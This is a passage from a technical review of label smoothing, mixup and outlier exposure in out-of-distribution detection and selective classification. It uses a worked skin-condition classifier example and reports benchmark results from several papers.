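Wan and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks and tested them on near and far unseen classes. The outliers came from 597 Tiny ImageNet classes for the CIFAR networks and from the other 800 ImageNet classes for the ImageNet200 networks. The AUROC values are for MSP, and the AOE rows are for the joint version.

| Known classes | Outlier labels | AUROC, near | AUROC, far | Accuracy |
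|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No outliers | 88.03% | 90.73% | 95.06% |
| CIFAR-10 | Uniform | 94.82% | 96.00% | 94.63% |
| CIFAR-10 | AOE | 95.64% | 97.04% | 94.79% |
| CIFAR-100 | No outliers | 80.27% | 77.76% | 77.25% |
| CIFAR-100 | Uniform | 88.30% | 81.41% | 76.84% |
| CIFAR-100 | AOE | 88.32% | 86.04% | 76.90% |
| ImageNet200 | No outliers | 83.34% | 90.13% | 86.37% |
| ImageNet200 | Uniform | 84.51% | 88.21% | 85.78% |
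| ImageNet200 | AOE | 85.57% | 89.24% | 86.49% |

AOE matched or beat uniform labels in every column. On far classes for ImageNet200, though, both methods did worse than a network trained without outliers. The outliers there were other ImageNet classes, so this may be another case where training on close outliers doesn't help a network detect distant inputs.

The large gains on CIFAR's near test sets probably overstate how much training on outliers helps. One of the two near test sets is drawn from Tiny ImageNet, which also supplied the outliers. The test classes do not overlap with the outlier classes, but the network could have learned to recognise visual traits shared by images in that collection. On ImageNet200, where the near test sets come from separate collections, uniform labels added only 1.2 points.

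AOE's largest gain over uniform labels, 4.6 points on far classes for CIFAR-100, also depended on the network, and fell to 0.8 points with a wide residual network and 0.9 with a DenseNet. The reductions in FPR95 of up to 9.11 points in the abstract are based on the better of the joint and alternating versions for each test, but a developer would have to choose one version.

Preserving resemblances does not explain all of the 4.6-point gain. As a control, Wan and colleagues gave the outliers random soft labels, which contain no information about the images. AUROC on far classes for CIFAR-100 was 84.11%, more than halfway from uniform labels to AOE. Random hard labels reached 83.60%, although a class drawn evenly at random gives the same average gradient as a uniform label. On CIFAR-10, random labels did not improve on uniform ones for far classes, so AOE's one-point gain there needs another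 explanation.

The paper also states that AOE adds little when the outliers are very different from all known classes, because the softened predictions are then already close to uniform. AOE is most worth trying when the outliers resemble some known classes, as other rashes would for the skin tool.

### Blending two known images

Collecting outliers takes work, and mixup avoids it by making unfamiliar images out of known ones. It blends two training images and their labels in the same proportions:

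mixed image = (1 − a) × image A + a × image B

mixed label = (1 − a) × label A + a × label B

Blending 70% of an eczema photograph with 30% of a mole photograph gives a target of 0.7 for eczema, 0.3 for mole and 0 for every other class. The network trains on the blends instead of the original photographs.

*Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection* compares the top logits of mixed, known and unseen images. As *a* rises from 0 towards 0.5, mixed images become easier to distinguish from known ones and harder to distinguish from unseen ones. This fits the earlier model of an unseen input as a blend of features from two known classes, with moderate logits for both.

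Mixed images could therefore stand in for outliers, but mixup gives them the wrong label for this. With targets of 0.7 and 0.3, the loss is lowest when the eczema and mole logits differ by ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. The other three conditions have a target of 0, so the loss keeps falling as the eczema and mole logits rise further above the other three logits. Mixup thus pushes the top logits up on images that resemble outliers, whereas a uniform label would push them down. Xiong and colleagues conclude that mixup makes known images harder to separate from mixed ones, and probably from images of unseen classes too.

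RegMixup keeps the original images and adds the blends as a second cross-entropy (CE) term:

loss = CE(one-hot, known image) + CE(mixed label, mixed image)

The known images keep their hard labels, as in outlier exposure. Xiong and colleagues compared both methods on ImageNet200, using MLS as the score, and added their own loss that separates known from mixed images.

| Training | AUROC | FPR95 | Accuracy |
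|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recipe | 87.00% | 46.90% | 86.37% |
| With mixup | 84.00% | 57.81% | 86.87% |
| With RegMixup | 86.97% | 48.03% | 87.58% |
| With RegMixup and the separation loss | 87.72% | 42.09% | 87.28% |

RegMixup avoided almost all of the harm that mixup does to AUROC and was more accurate than both mixup and the plain recipe. Blending images therefore does not have to harm detection much if the network is also trained on the original images with hard labels.

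AUROC was 0.72 points higher with the separation loss than with the plain recipe. This is probably more than noise, since Wan and colleagues found a standard deviation of about 0.1 points between ordinary networks on the same benchmark.

### The separation loss, step by step

The loss compares a known image with a blend that contains it:

1. The network computes logits v for the known image and u for the blend.
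2. The method adds up the exponentials of each set of logits and finds the blend's share of the total: P = Σ_k exp(u_k) / (Σ_k exp(v_k) + Σ_k exp(u_k)).
3. It sets a target for this share. If b is the larger of a and 1 − a, the target is P* = b/(1 + b).
4. It adds the penalty −P* log P − (1 − P*) log(1 − P) to the RegMixup loss.

With a = 0, the blend is just the known image, so P and P* are both 0.5. P* is 0.41 for a 70:30 blend and 0.33 for an equal blend, so the logits should be lower when the images are mixed more evenly.

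The penalty is lowest when the blend's sum of exponentials is b times the known image's. The logarithm of each sum is the negative energy, so the known image's negative energy should be higher by −ln b, which is 0.36 for a 70:30 blend (b = 0.7) and 0.69 for an equal one (b = 0.5).

Xiong and colleagues describe the result as a fixed ratio between the two top logits, which is very different from what the formula requires. Suppose a known photograph has a top logit of 4 and a negative energy of 4.06. By their description, an equal blend should have a top logit of 2, but the formula only requires a negative energy of 3.37.

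The formula also penalises gaps that are too wide. If the equal blend already had a negative energy of 2, the loss would push it up towards 3.37. The loss may therefore work mainly by correcting blends that score as high as the photographs they came from, since it cannot work by forcing a wide margin between known and mixed images. Known and mixed images were easier to tell apart in the network trained with this loss than in one trained with RegMixup alone.

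#### The full AugRevise recipe

AugRevise, the recipe from the earlier test of label smoothing, combines RegMixup and the separation loss with random erasing and TrivialAugment, then retrains the head. It raised AUROC by 0.9 points over the plain recipe on ImageNet200. The gains with MLS were larger on CIFAR-100 (from 80.36% to 83.69%) and the full ImageNet (from 83.02% to 84.77%). AUROC with KNN also rose on all three datasets, by 0.5 to 2.6 points, so the benefit isn't limited to the logits.

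These averages combine near and far unseen classes, so they don't show how much the recipe would help the skin tool with an unfamiliar rash. Blends of eczema and psoriasis might resemble such a rash more than blends of eczema and mole, but Xiong and colleagues did not test whether the choice of pairs matters.

Label smoothing lowered the recipe's AUROC from 87.88% to 87.17% in that earlier test, so a developer who adopts AugRevise should keep hard labels for the known images and use soft labels only for the blends.

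## Testing a detector trained with soft labels

Many comparisons of hard and soft labels changed several parts of training at once, used a single detection score, or averaged results across near and far unseen classes. A developer can avoid these problems by planning the whole test before training.

### The procedure

1. Divide the classes. Leave some known classes out of training to tune the detector, and leave out different ones for the final test. Both groups should include near and far classes.
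2. Train two networks from the same initial weights, one with hard labels and one with soft labels. Keep the images, augmentation, weight decay and number of passes the same.
3. Repeat the pair with at least three random seeds.
4. Score every network with at least one logit score, such as the maximum logit score (MLS), and one feature score, such as the nearest-neighbour score (KNN).
5. Set a separate threshold for each network and score, using validation images from known classes.
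6. Choose ε and any other settings on the tuning classes.
7. Run the chosen networks once on the test classes. Report near and far classes separately, and report errors on known classes as a second test.

Xia and colleagues followed the second step closely in their study of selective classification. They varied only ε, used simple training recipes and left out mixup and CutMix, because both change the labels. A developer whose final recipe includes mixup should use it in both networks, since smoothing may have a different effect when combined with mixup. Weight decay should be the same in both networks and set to a sensible value; Rabin and colleagues' baseline had none. In a two-stage recipe like Bahavan and colleagues', only the encoder's labels should differ, and both heads should learn from hard labels.

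Using two scores shows whether the effect of the labels depends on the score. *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (Van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues, 2026) measures the contribution of a training method by holding the score fixed, and that of a score by holding the training fixed. In a similar comparison, the newer recipe for ResNet-50 lowered AUROC by 10.2 points with MLS but only 0.7 with KNN. Testing with one score would not have revealed this 9.5-point difference, which is an interaction between the recipe and the score.

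Van den Bergh and colleagues suggest that the training method and the scoring method contribute almost independently to detection when training uses no outliers, but the only such training methods they tested were ordinary cross-entropy and ARPL, which learns points that represent what lies outside each class. The ResNet-50 results show that this independence does not hold for every training recipe that includes label smoothing.

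#### Keeping the test classes unseen

The classes used to test a detector should be absent from its tuning data as well as its training data. In *Known Meets Unknown*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025) treated half the classes in each of three datasets as unseen. They put a fifth of the examples from those classes in the validation set and the rest in the test set, then chose the detection threshold and other settings by validation performance. Their results therefore measure how well the detector finds new examples of classes it was tuned on, which is easier than finding a class that nobody anticipated.

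Van den Bergh and colleagues also trained every network from scratch, so that pretraining could not leak information about the test classes.

#### Testing at a realistic scale

Detectors trained with outliers also need a test of realistic size. Van den Bergh and colleagues compared small tests that used four known classes from CIFAR-10 with tests on the far, intermediate and near divisions of ImageNet. Outlier exposure and a related method did well in the small tests, but on ImageNet they could do worse than ordinary training.

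They call the cause magnitude collapse. These methods train the network to give outliers short feature vectors. Known classes that resemble the outliers also get shorter feature vectors, and the network classifies them less accurately. In the small tests, few known classes resembled the outliers, so those tests did not reveal the problem.

If developers train the skin tool on other rashes with uniform labels, it could accept 95% of cases of known conditions overall but still often reject eczema. They should therefore report the acceptance rate and accuracy for each known condition.

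### Setting the threshold

Suppose the developers of the skin tool hold back 1,000 photographs of the five known conditions for validation. They sort the scores and use the 51st lowest as the threshold, accepting any photograph that scores at least that much. This rejects 50 photographs and accepts the other 950, or 95%.

The share of new photographs of known classes that pass should have a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points with 1,000 validation photographs, and about 2.2 points with 100. Zhao and colleagues describe a common alternative that sets the threshold at the lowest confidence on any example from a known class. That rule depends on a single image, so one badly blurred photograph could make the tool accept almost everything.

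Suppose the threshold for maximum softmax probability (MSP) on the hard-label network is 0.93. The developers then test the tool on another 1,000 photographs of known conditions and 100 of unseen conditions.

| MSP | Known, right diagnosis | Known, wrong diagnosis | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.998 or more | 448 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.93 to 0.998 | 462 | 38 | 35 |
| Below 0.93 | 20 | 30 | 60 |

The tool accepts 950 of the 1,000 known photographs and 40 of the 100 unseen ones, so its false-positive rate is 40%. It correctly diagnoses 910 of the 1,000 known photographs, or 91%. These two rates give one point on the OSCR curve.

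How useful a flag is also depends on how common unseen conditions are. Here the tool flags 110 photographs, and 60 of them (55%) show unseen conditions. With the same error rates but only 10 unseen photographs among the 1,000 known ones, it would flag 56, and only 6 of those would show unseen conditions.

With only one hundred unseen photographs, the false-positive rate of 40% also has a standard error of about five percentage points, and an AUROC near 80% would have one of roughly two to three. Training more networks does not remove this error, because they are all tested on the same photographs. Comparing the hard-label and smoothed networks on the same photographs cancels part of it.

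#### Why the old threshold fails after smoothing

Suppose the developers switch to a network trained with ε = 0.1. If both networks fit their targets perfectly, an MSP of m becomes 0.9m + 0.02, and no photograph can score above 0.92.

| Network | Threshold | Known accepted | Unseen accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 0.93 | 950 | 40 |
| Smoothed | 0.93 | 0 | 0 |
| Smoothed | 0.857 | 950 | 40 |

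With the old threshold, the tool rejects every photograph, so a developer who looked only at the unseen photographs would conclude that smoothing had produced a perfect detector. A threshold of 0.857 restores the original result, because the formula preserves the order of the scores.

Real smoothed networks do not follow the formula exactly, so the old threshold would let some photographs through, and converting it with the formula would be unreliable. The developers should compute a new threshold from the smoothed network's validation scores. Even two networks trained with the same labels but different seeds need separate thresholds.

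A maximum logit score (MLS) threshold chosen for a hard-label network can also be too high for a network trained with soft labels. With five classes and ε = 0.1, a perfectly fitted photograph from a known class has a top logit of about 3.1 if the logits average zero, so a threshold of 6 would reject it.

With KNN, the error could go the other way. In tests by Bahri and colleagues, smoothing shortened the distances to the training data for both known and unfamiliar inputs. If it does so here, a detector that keeps the hard-label network's distance limit would accept more unseen photographs than the developers expect.

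### Two versions of FPR95

FPR95 has two definitions, one that counts known inputs as positive and one that counts unseen inputs as positive, and they can give different values for the same detector. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) points out that researchers switch between them without saying so.

| Positive inputs | Threshold | False positives | FPR95 |
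|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Accepts 950 of 1,000 known photographs | 40 of 100 unseen photographs accepted | 40% |
| Unseen | Flags 95 of 100 unseen photographs | 550 of 1,000 known photographs flagged | 55% |

The first definition, which the benchmark *OpenOOD* (2022) also uses, matches how a developer sets the threshold in practice. The second makes the threshold depend on the unseen test images, so a developer could not set it in advance from known data. With 100 unseen photographs, the threshold depends on only the few that score highest, which makes it noisy but sensitive to unseen conditions that closely resemble known ones.

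Some papers instead report the true-negative rate at the same threshold, which is 100% minus FPR95. AUROC is the same whether inputs from known or unseen classes count as positive, as long as the direction of the score is also reversed. The area under the precision-recall curve does change, so anyone reporting it should also state which inputs count as positive.

### Errors on known classes

The skin tool also misdiagnoses 40 of the known photographs it accepts, the same number as for unseen ones. AUROC and FPR95 do not count these errors, so selective classification needs a separate test that compares the scores of right and wrong predictions on known images.

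The usual measures are coverage, the share of known inputs that the classifier accepts, and risk, the share of accepted predictions that are wrong. At a threshold of 0.93, the tool's coverage is 95% and its risk is 4.2% (40 out of 950), compared with 7% if it accepts everything. Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives a risk-coverage curve, and a smaller area under it is better.

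#### Smoothing across tasks and architectures

Xia and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer on ImageNet with different amounts of smoothing. They evaluated the networks on 40,000 photographs, using MSP as the score. Smoothing slightly lowered the error rate at full coverage, but raised it when the networks withheld their less confident predictions. To keep errors among accepted predictions to at most 1%, the smoothed networks had to reject almost every photograph.

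The researchers then added 50,889 sketches of the same ImageNet classes and accepted the most confident 10% of the combined set, or 9,088 images. The table shows how many of the accepted images each network misclassified.

| ε | ResNet-50, photographs | ResNet-50, sketches | Transformer, photographs | Transformer, sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (hard labels) | 94 | 74 | 90 | 35 |
| 0.1 | 174 | 296 | 158 | 102 |
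| 0.2 | 225 | 549 | 196 | 161 |
| 0.3 | 258 | 647 | 254 | 294 |

Smoothing with ε = 0.1 raised total errors from 168 to 470 for ResNet-50 (from 1.8% to 5.2% of the accepted images) and from 125 to 260 for the transformer. The counts have no error bars, but they rise at every step in both architectures, which is hard to explain by chance.

The sketches account for most of the increase in ResNet-50's errors. With label smoothing, the network accepted 1,666 sketches instead of 1,148, and its error rate on accepted sketches rose from 6.4% to 17.8%. Smoothing therefore did more harm on images the network had learned less well.

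The same pattern appeared in a network that labels the pixels of street scenes. In one scene, the hard-label and smoothed networks both mistook part of a pavement for road, but this error was among the smoothed network's most confident predictions. Smoothing also worsened the risk-coverage curve of a CIFAR-100 classifier without improving its accuracy.

According to Xia and colleagues, label smoothing does the damage by lowering the top logit more for correct predictions than for wrong ones. Logit normalisation, applied after training, can undo much of this damage.

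### Why the two tests can disagree

These experiments are strong evidence that smoothing harms selective classification, but they do not establish its effect on novel-class detection. Even the most unfamiliar images in the experiment, such as sketches of dogs, belonged to one of the network's classes.

*OpenMix* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) compared how well classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with each method detected misclassified CIFAR-10 images and unfamiliar images from six other collections. The table gives FPR95 for a wide residual network, where lower is better. For misclassified images, FPR95 is the share of wrong predictions accepted when 95% of correct ones are accepted.

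| Method | Misclassified images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, MSP | 30.2% | 40.8% |
| Ordinary training, MLS | 37.0% | 26.7% |
| Ordinary training, energy | 39.1% | 25.5% |
| Outlier exposure, MSP | 38.8% | 3.5% |
| LogitNorm, MSP | 46.1% | 13.0% |
| OpenMix, MSP | 22.1% | 16.9% |

Replacing MSP with MLS or energy, with no change to training, improved the detection of unfamiliar images but worsened the detection of errors. Training with outlier exposure or with LogitNorm, a loss that limits the effect of logit size, had the same two effects. Outlier exposure also improved one kind of detection and worsened the other with two other architectures.

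Outlier exposure does less harm when measured by AUROC. For the wide residual network, AUROC for detecting errors barely changed on CIFAR-10 (93.14% with ordinary training and 93.09% with outlier exposure) and fell from 88.5% to 86.4% on CIFAR-100. Much of the harm on CIFAR-10 therefore occurred at the threshold that FPR95 uses.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the conflict to a change in the features: outlier exposure reduced the distances within classes relative to the distances between them. Tighter clusters leave room for unseen classes, but they also make errors harder to detect, because a misclassified image lies close to correctly classified images of the class it was mistaken for. The researchers compare this contraction to the effect of label smoothing.

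If the comparison holds, smoothing could harm error detection while helping a feature score detect unseen classes. But the conflict between these two tasks was measured with outlier exposure, LogitNorm and changes of score, not with label smoothing. Smoothing can also harm both tasks, since it lowered AUROC for unseen classes under MLS in Xiong and colleagues' controlled experiment.

#### A method that improves both

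The OpenMix row shows that a method can improve one task without harming the other. OpenMix adds a class for outliers and trains on blends of an image from a known class and an outlier. A blend that is 70% eczema and 30% burn, where burn is the outlier, would get a target of 0.7 for eczema and 0.3 for the outlier class.

In a test with another network, Zhu and colleagues found that assigning the outlier's share to the extra class lowered FPR95 for errors from 43.3% with ordinary training to 39.6%. Spreading that share evenly over the known classes instead raised it to 61.8%. A developer who tries soft labels on blended outliers should therefore measure both tasks before deciding how to assign the outlier's share.

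### Unseen inputs with high confidence

AUROC and FPR95 average over all unseen inputs, but the most dangerous ones may be those that look so much like a known class that nobody reviews the prediction. For these cases, Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, propose measuring how often the detector accepts unseen inputs to which the classifier assigns a confidence of at least 0.9.

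The MSP detector for a bird classifier accepted 16.3% of all unseen birds, but 44.2% of those with a confidence of at least 0.9. Since it rejected some birds with confidence above 0.9, its threshold must also have been above 0.9, so every unseen bird it accepted was in this high-confidence group. The group therefore made up about 37% of all unseen birds (16.3% / 44.2%).

#### Stronger encoders

Chen and colleagues also compared two encoders on aircraft, a ResNet-50 and DINOv2, a large pretrained vision model. With MSP, the system accepted and correctly classified 10.1% of known aircraft when it used the ResNet-50 and 49.5% when it used DINOv2. However, the share of high-confidence unseen aircraft that it accepted also rose, from 48.4% to 86.9%.

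The paper concludes that stronger encoders can increase the risk. Its figures show that a strong encoder does not remove the risk, but they don't establish that it increases it, because the two systems worked at very different settings. A system that correctly accepts only a tenth of known aircraft has less opportunity to accept unseen ones. A fair comparison would adjust the thresholds until both systems rejected the same share of known aircraft.

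#### Checking the predicted class

Chen and colleagues' own detector, EGUR-A, checks whether the input fits the class that the classifier predicted. For example, it tests whether the input is close enough to that class's training images and whether another class is almost as close. The check with the weakest result determines a risk score, which EGUR-A combines with a measure of how far the features lie from the main directions of variation in the known data.

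When all the detectors were set to reject the same share of known inputs, EGUR-A accepted fewer high-confidence unseen inputs than the others on birds, aircraft and ImageNet. On birds, it accepted 19.8% of them, compared with 33.8% when using the distance from the main directions alone. On aircraft, both accepted about 7%, so the class checks added nothing. At these settings, EGUR-A also rejected 41% of known birds and 70% of known aircraft, which would be far too many for most uses.

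#### Adapting the measure to smoothed networks

A fixed confidence threshold of 0.9 doesn't work for comparing detectors trained with hard and smoothed labels. For the skin tool, smoothing with ε = 0.2 sets a target of 0.84 for the labelled condition, so few photographs would reach 0.9. The measure could then improve only because confidence fell, or become undefined because no photograph of an unseen condition reached the threshold.

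A cutoff based on the known scores avoids this problem. For each network, the developers could find the score that half of the known photographs exceed, then count how many unseen photographs also exceed it. In the worked example, five unseen photographs score at least 0.998, higher than 550 of the 1,000 known ones, so a threshold high enough to reject all five would also reject more than half of the known photographs. The developers should look at each of these five photographs and record which condition the tool predicted, since another score or an extra training class might help distinguish them from the condition they resemble.

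### Text, network traffic and language models

Most of the evidence about smoothing and unseen classes comes from images, where smoothing harms logit scores but does little harm to feature scores. Among the studies above, the closest test outside images is Abbasi's work on encrypted network traffic, which is too narrow to show whether this pattern holds more widely.

Selective classification has been tested on slightly more kinds of data. Xia and colleagues trained small networks on data about bank customers and online shoppers, and another on film reviews. Each task had two classes, and ε was 0.6, which gives the correct class a target of 0.7. Smoothing worsened the area under the risk-coverage curve in all three cases, even on the film reviews, where it lowered the overall error rate. These results agree with those from images, but they concern errors on known classes rather than detection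 of unseen ones.

#### Customer requests that match no intent

A text classifier that sorts customer requests into a fixed list of intents can receive requests that belong to a class outside that list. For example, a banking assistant might recognise "check balance" and "report lost card" but receive a question about a mortgage. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (2019) provides 150 intents together with requests that fit none of them.

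The dataset paper chooses the threshold with the best validation score, counting out-of-scope requests as an extra intent, so tuning requires examples of such requests. *DROID* (2025) sets a single threshold using only validation data from known intents, although it trains on artificial outliers and unrelated text. A developer could test soft labels on this task with the same procedure as for images, holding out whole intents instead of individual requests. For example, "report stolen card" would be a near unseen intent, and a question about the weather would be a far one.

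#### Robustness and calibration in language models

*In and Out-of-Domain Text Adversarial Robustness via Label Smoothing* (2022) studies how text classifiers trained with label smoothing handle deliberate attempts to fool them. Besides uniform smoothing, it describes a version that moves the whole smoothed share to the class the model considers least likely. These attacks don't test detection of unseen classes, because the altered text still belongs to a known class.

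The main concern with language models has been calibration after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) finds that tuning worsened calibration in every language tested, including languages unlikely to appear in the tuning data, and considers smoothing as a remedy. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* finds that smoothing can preserve calibration but is much less effective in some settings, and links this difference to the size of the model's features and vocabulary.

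These results do not transfer easily to novel-class detection, because a language model's classes are the tokens in its vocabulary. Smoothing spreads probability over possible next tokens, whereas an unfamiliar request usually consists of familiar tokens. There are also many more classes. With 100,000 tokens and ε = 0.1, the optimal logit gap is 13.7, about three times the gap for ten classes.

A language model that assigns requests to a fixed list of categories, such as a safety classifier that sorts harmful requests by type, is closer to the image classifiers. It may receive requests involving a new type of harm. Its developers could smooth the labels over the categories, hold out whole categories for testing, and compare a score from the category logits with one from the features. The same test would suit an audio classifier that has to flag unfamiliar sounds. The image results suggest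 that the logit score would cause more problems, but they are too narrow to replace the test.

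## Repairing a model already trained with smoothing

A developer who downloads a trained classifier can't change the labels it was trained on, but can change the detection score or retrain the head. Which change is worth making depends on whether the original training used smoothing or mixup.

### Finding out how the model was trained

The training script or configuration file is better evidence of whether a model was trained with smoothing than the paper. Xia and colleagues note that smoothing is so common in ImageNet training that some papers on well-known classifiers don't mention it. For torchvision models, the version of the weights is enough, because the v2 recipe adds smoothing at ε = 0.1, mixup and CutMix to the v1 recipe.

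If the recipe is missing, the logits contain two clues. One is the gap between the true class's logit and the average of the others, measured on correctly classified training images. Smoothing makes these gaps cluster around one value with few extremes. Rearranging the formula for the optimal gap gives an estimate of the smoothing strength:

ε ≈ C / (C − 1 + exp(gap))

If the skin tool's gaps clustered around 3.83, for example, exp(3.83) is about 46, so ε would be about 5/50, or 0.1. This estimate is rough because weight decay also limits the gap. A narrow peak also doesn't prove that the model was trained with smoothing, since Krumpl and colleagues found that mixup, CutMix and the torchvision v2 recipe all narrow the range of top logits.

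The other clue comes from held-out images of known classes. The developer groups predictions with nearly equal maximum softmax probability (MSP) and compares the top logits of the correct and incorrect predictions in each group. Higher top logits on the incorrect predictions suggest smoothing. Xia and colleagues saw this pattern using MSP groups 0.05 wide, but they did not measure how often it would correctly identify a smoothed model.

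A small set of images from unseen classes gives a more direct answer, because it shows whether the logit scores have degraded. On ResNet-50 v1, the maximum logit score (MLS) and the energy score have almost the same AUROC, 83.0% and 82.7%. On v2, Xiong and colleagues report 72.8% for MLS and 52.9% for energy. A large gap between these two AUROCs, or an MLS AUROC far below that of the nearest-neighbour score (KNN), is a good reason to attempt a repair, whatever the cause.

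### Changing the score

The easiest repair is to keep the classifier unchanged and compute the detection score from its features. Krumpl and colleagues recommend KNN, GRAM and RMDS for strongly regularised models. GRAM uses feature statistics from several layers, and RMDS is a variant of the Mahalanobis distance. Across their ResNet-50 models, GRAM's AUROC averaged only 1.7 points below its value on the ordinary classifier.

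On ResNet-50 v2, almost all of KNN's advantage over MLS is on far unseen classes, where its AUROC is 89.1% against 76.5% for MLS. On near unseen classes, KNN reaches 70.8% and MLS 69.2%. Switching from MLS to KNN would therefore barely help a skin-condition classifier whose unseen conditions resemble the known ones.

KNN also needs the training images, or at least their features. Storing 2,048 single-precision features for each of the 1.28 million ImageNet images takes about 10 gigabytes.

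Feature scores are also poor at finding errors on known classes. Krumpl and colleagues report an average AUROC of 84.8% for MSP at separating right predictions from wrong ones, 63.2% for KNN and 50.0% for GRAM, which is no better than guessing. A tool that switches to KNN to detect unseen conditions should keep a second score to flag doubtful diagnoses of known ones.

GEN is a kind of entropy calculated from the highest softmax probabilities. Its AUROC fell by only 0.9 points on ResNet-50, 0.9 on RegNet and 1.6 on MobileNet between v1 and v2, while MLS lost 10.2, 8.1 and 3.0. On ResNet-50 v2, GEN reaches 82.5%, higher than KNN, and needs no stored features. It is worth trying before retraining the model.

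### Dividing the logits by their norm

Logit normalisation, which Cattelan and Silva proposed in 2024 for selective classification, also needs no retraining. It replaces MSP with

score = max_k (z_k − m) / (Σ_k |z_k − m|^p)^(1/p)

Here m is the average of the input's logits, and p is a constant. Xia and colleagues choose p by trying several values on validation images and keeping the one that gives the smallest area under the risk-coverage curve. The predicted class stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

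The three invented photographs below show the effect with p = 2. Each has an average logit of zero, and the tool diagnoses eczema in all three.

| Photograph | Logits | MSP | MLS | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eczema | 2.44, −0.61, −0.61, −0.61, −0.61 | 0.84 | 2.44 | 0.89 |
| Psoriasis, misdiagnosed | 4.0, 2.3, −2.1, −2.1, −2.1 | 0.84 | 4.00 | 0.68 |
| Unseen rash | 0.8, −0.2, −0.2, −0.2, −0.2 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

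MSP can't separate the correct diagnosis from the misdiagnosis, and MLS ranks the misdiagnosis higher. Dividing the top logit by the norm of the logit vector ranks the correct diagnosis higher. For the correctly diagnosed eczema photograph, the norm is √(2.44² + 4 × 0.61²) = 2.73, so the score is 2.44/2.73 = 0.89. The misdiagnosed photograph has a larger top logit, but its norm is 5.88, so its score is only 0.68.

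#### Why it undoes uneven suppression

Because smoothing lowers the top logit less on likely errors, wrong predictions tend to have higher top logits than right ones with the same MSP. Xia and colleagues prove that the normalised score reflects this difference, while MSP does not. If all the logits are positive and not all equal, adding a positive constant to each one lowers the ratio of the top logit to the norm. With two logits and p = 2, for example, 4 and 1 give 0.97, while 6 and 3 give 0.89, although the softmax probabilities are identical. Normalisation thus lowers the scores that smoothing had left too high.

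The proof doesn't exactly apply to the formula in use, because subtracting m removes any constant added to every logit and leaves some logits negative. The argument still works approximately because the largest positive logits dominate both softmax and the norm. In the table, the misdiagnosed photograph has two large logits where the eczema photograph has one, and the second large logit raises the norm.

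Normalisation greatly improved selective classification for the smoothed ResNet-50, and brought two other smoothed networks, a transformer and a street-scene model, close to their hard-label versions in performance. It made little difference to networks trained on hard labels, whose top logits add little information about errors beyond MSP.

#### Unseen classes are another matter

This evidence covers only errors on known classes. None of the studies of smoothing discussed here tests whether logit normalisation restores the detection of unseen classes. The most similar score in those studies, PostMax, divides the top logit by the length of the feature vector, but the experiments with it compared training methods rather than ways to repair a trained model.

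The table shows why the result might not carry over. The unseen rash has the same pattern of logits as the eczema photograph, but each logit is about a third as large. MSP and MLS both give the rash a low score. Normalisation removes this difference in size, so both photographs score 0.89. Since unseen inputs tend to have smaller logits than known ones, removing the difference could discard a useful signal. However, normalisation might help to flag an unseen rash that resembles two known conditions, because such a rash would have two large logits.

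A developer can use logit normalisation to withhold a smoothed classifier's doubtful diagnoses, but should test it on unseen classes before relying on it to detect them.

### Retraining the head

AugDelete, the repair that Xiong and colleagues propose for downloaded models, keeps the encoder and retrains only the head:

1. Run each labelled training image through the encoder once, without mixup, and store its features.
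2. Starting from the existing head, train on batches of stored features with ordinary cross-entropy and hard labels.
3. Attach the new head to the unchanged encoder.

The head was trained for 15 passes, with a learning rate starting at 0.01. A developer who has already stored features for KNN can retrain the head with little extra computation.

The repair doesn't need the full training set. Using 10% of the ImageNet images brought a significant improvement, and the benefit levelled off at 20% to 30%. But 10% of ImageNet is about 128 images per class. For a classifier of skin conditions with 100 photographs of each condition, 10% would be only ten per class, so its developers should use all 100.

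The table gives average AUROC over near and far unseen classes for ResNet-50.

| Score | v1 | v2 | v2 with retrained head |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLS | 83.02% | 72.84% | 83.08% |
| Energy | 82.68% | 52.88% | 81.83% |
| ASH | 83.97% | 53.53% | 81.70% |
| GEN | 83.31% | 82.46% | 83.10% |
| NNGuide | 86.68% | 65.77% | 77.54% |
| KNN | 80.64% | 79.91% | 79.91% |

MLS returns to v1's level, and accuracy falls only from 80.92% to 80.31%, still well above v1's 76.18%. KNN's results don't change because the features stay the same. GEN gains 0.6 points, so a developer who uses it has little reason to retrain the head.

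NNGuide recovers only about half of the performance it lost. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to damaged features, but KNN uses the same features and is only 0.7 points below its v1 result. NNGuide multiplies the energy score by a factor based on the nearest training examples, and the change in features made this factor harmful. It adds 4.0 points to the energy score's AUROC on v1 but subtracts 4.3 on the repaired v2.

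The repair also raised AUROC with MLS for all seven of the other torchvision architectures tested, but the results were uneven. A vision transformer improved from 75.9% to 85.9%. A wide ResNet-50 rose from 67.4% to 80.3%, which is 3.6 points below its v1 version. MobileNet gained 2.2 points of AUROC but lost 2.0 points of accuracy, which left it less accurate than its v1 version. A ResNet-50 from another library, timm, improved from 82.4% to 88.1%.

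#### Networks with smoothing alone

ResNet-50 v2 can't show how much of the damage from smoothing a new head removes, because other parts of the v2 recipe may have improved its encoder. The supplement to the same paper also reports networks that add only smoothing to the v1 recipe. Their average AUROC with MLS was:

| Known classes | Hard labels | Smoothed | Smoothed, retrained head |
|---|---|---|---|
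| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% | 84.1% | 91.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.4% | 79.4% | 80.2% |
| ImageNet200 | 87.0% | 84.0% | 84.9% |

(The supplement's repair table for CIFAR-10 appears to swap the smoothing and mixup rows, so the values here follow the accuracies in its other tables. The main paper also lists the 84.0% for ImageNet200 under mixup, for which the supplement gives 85.1%.)

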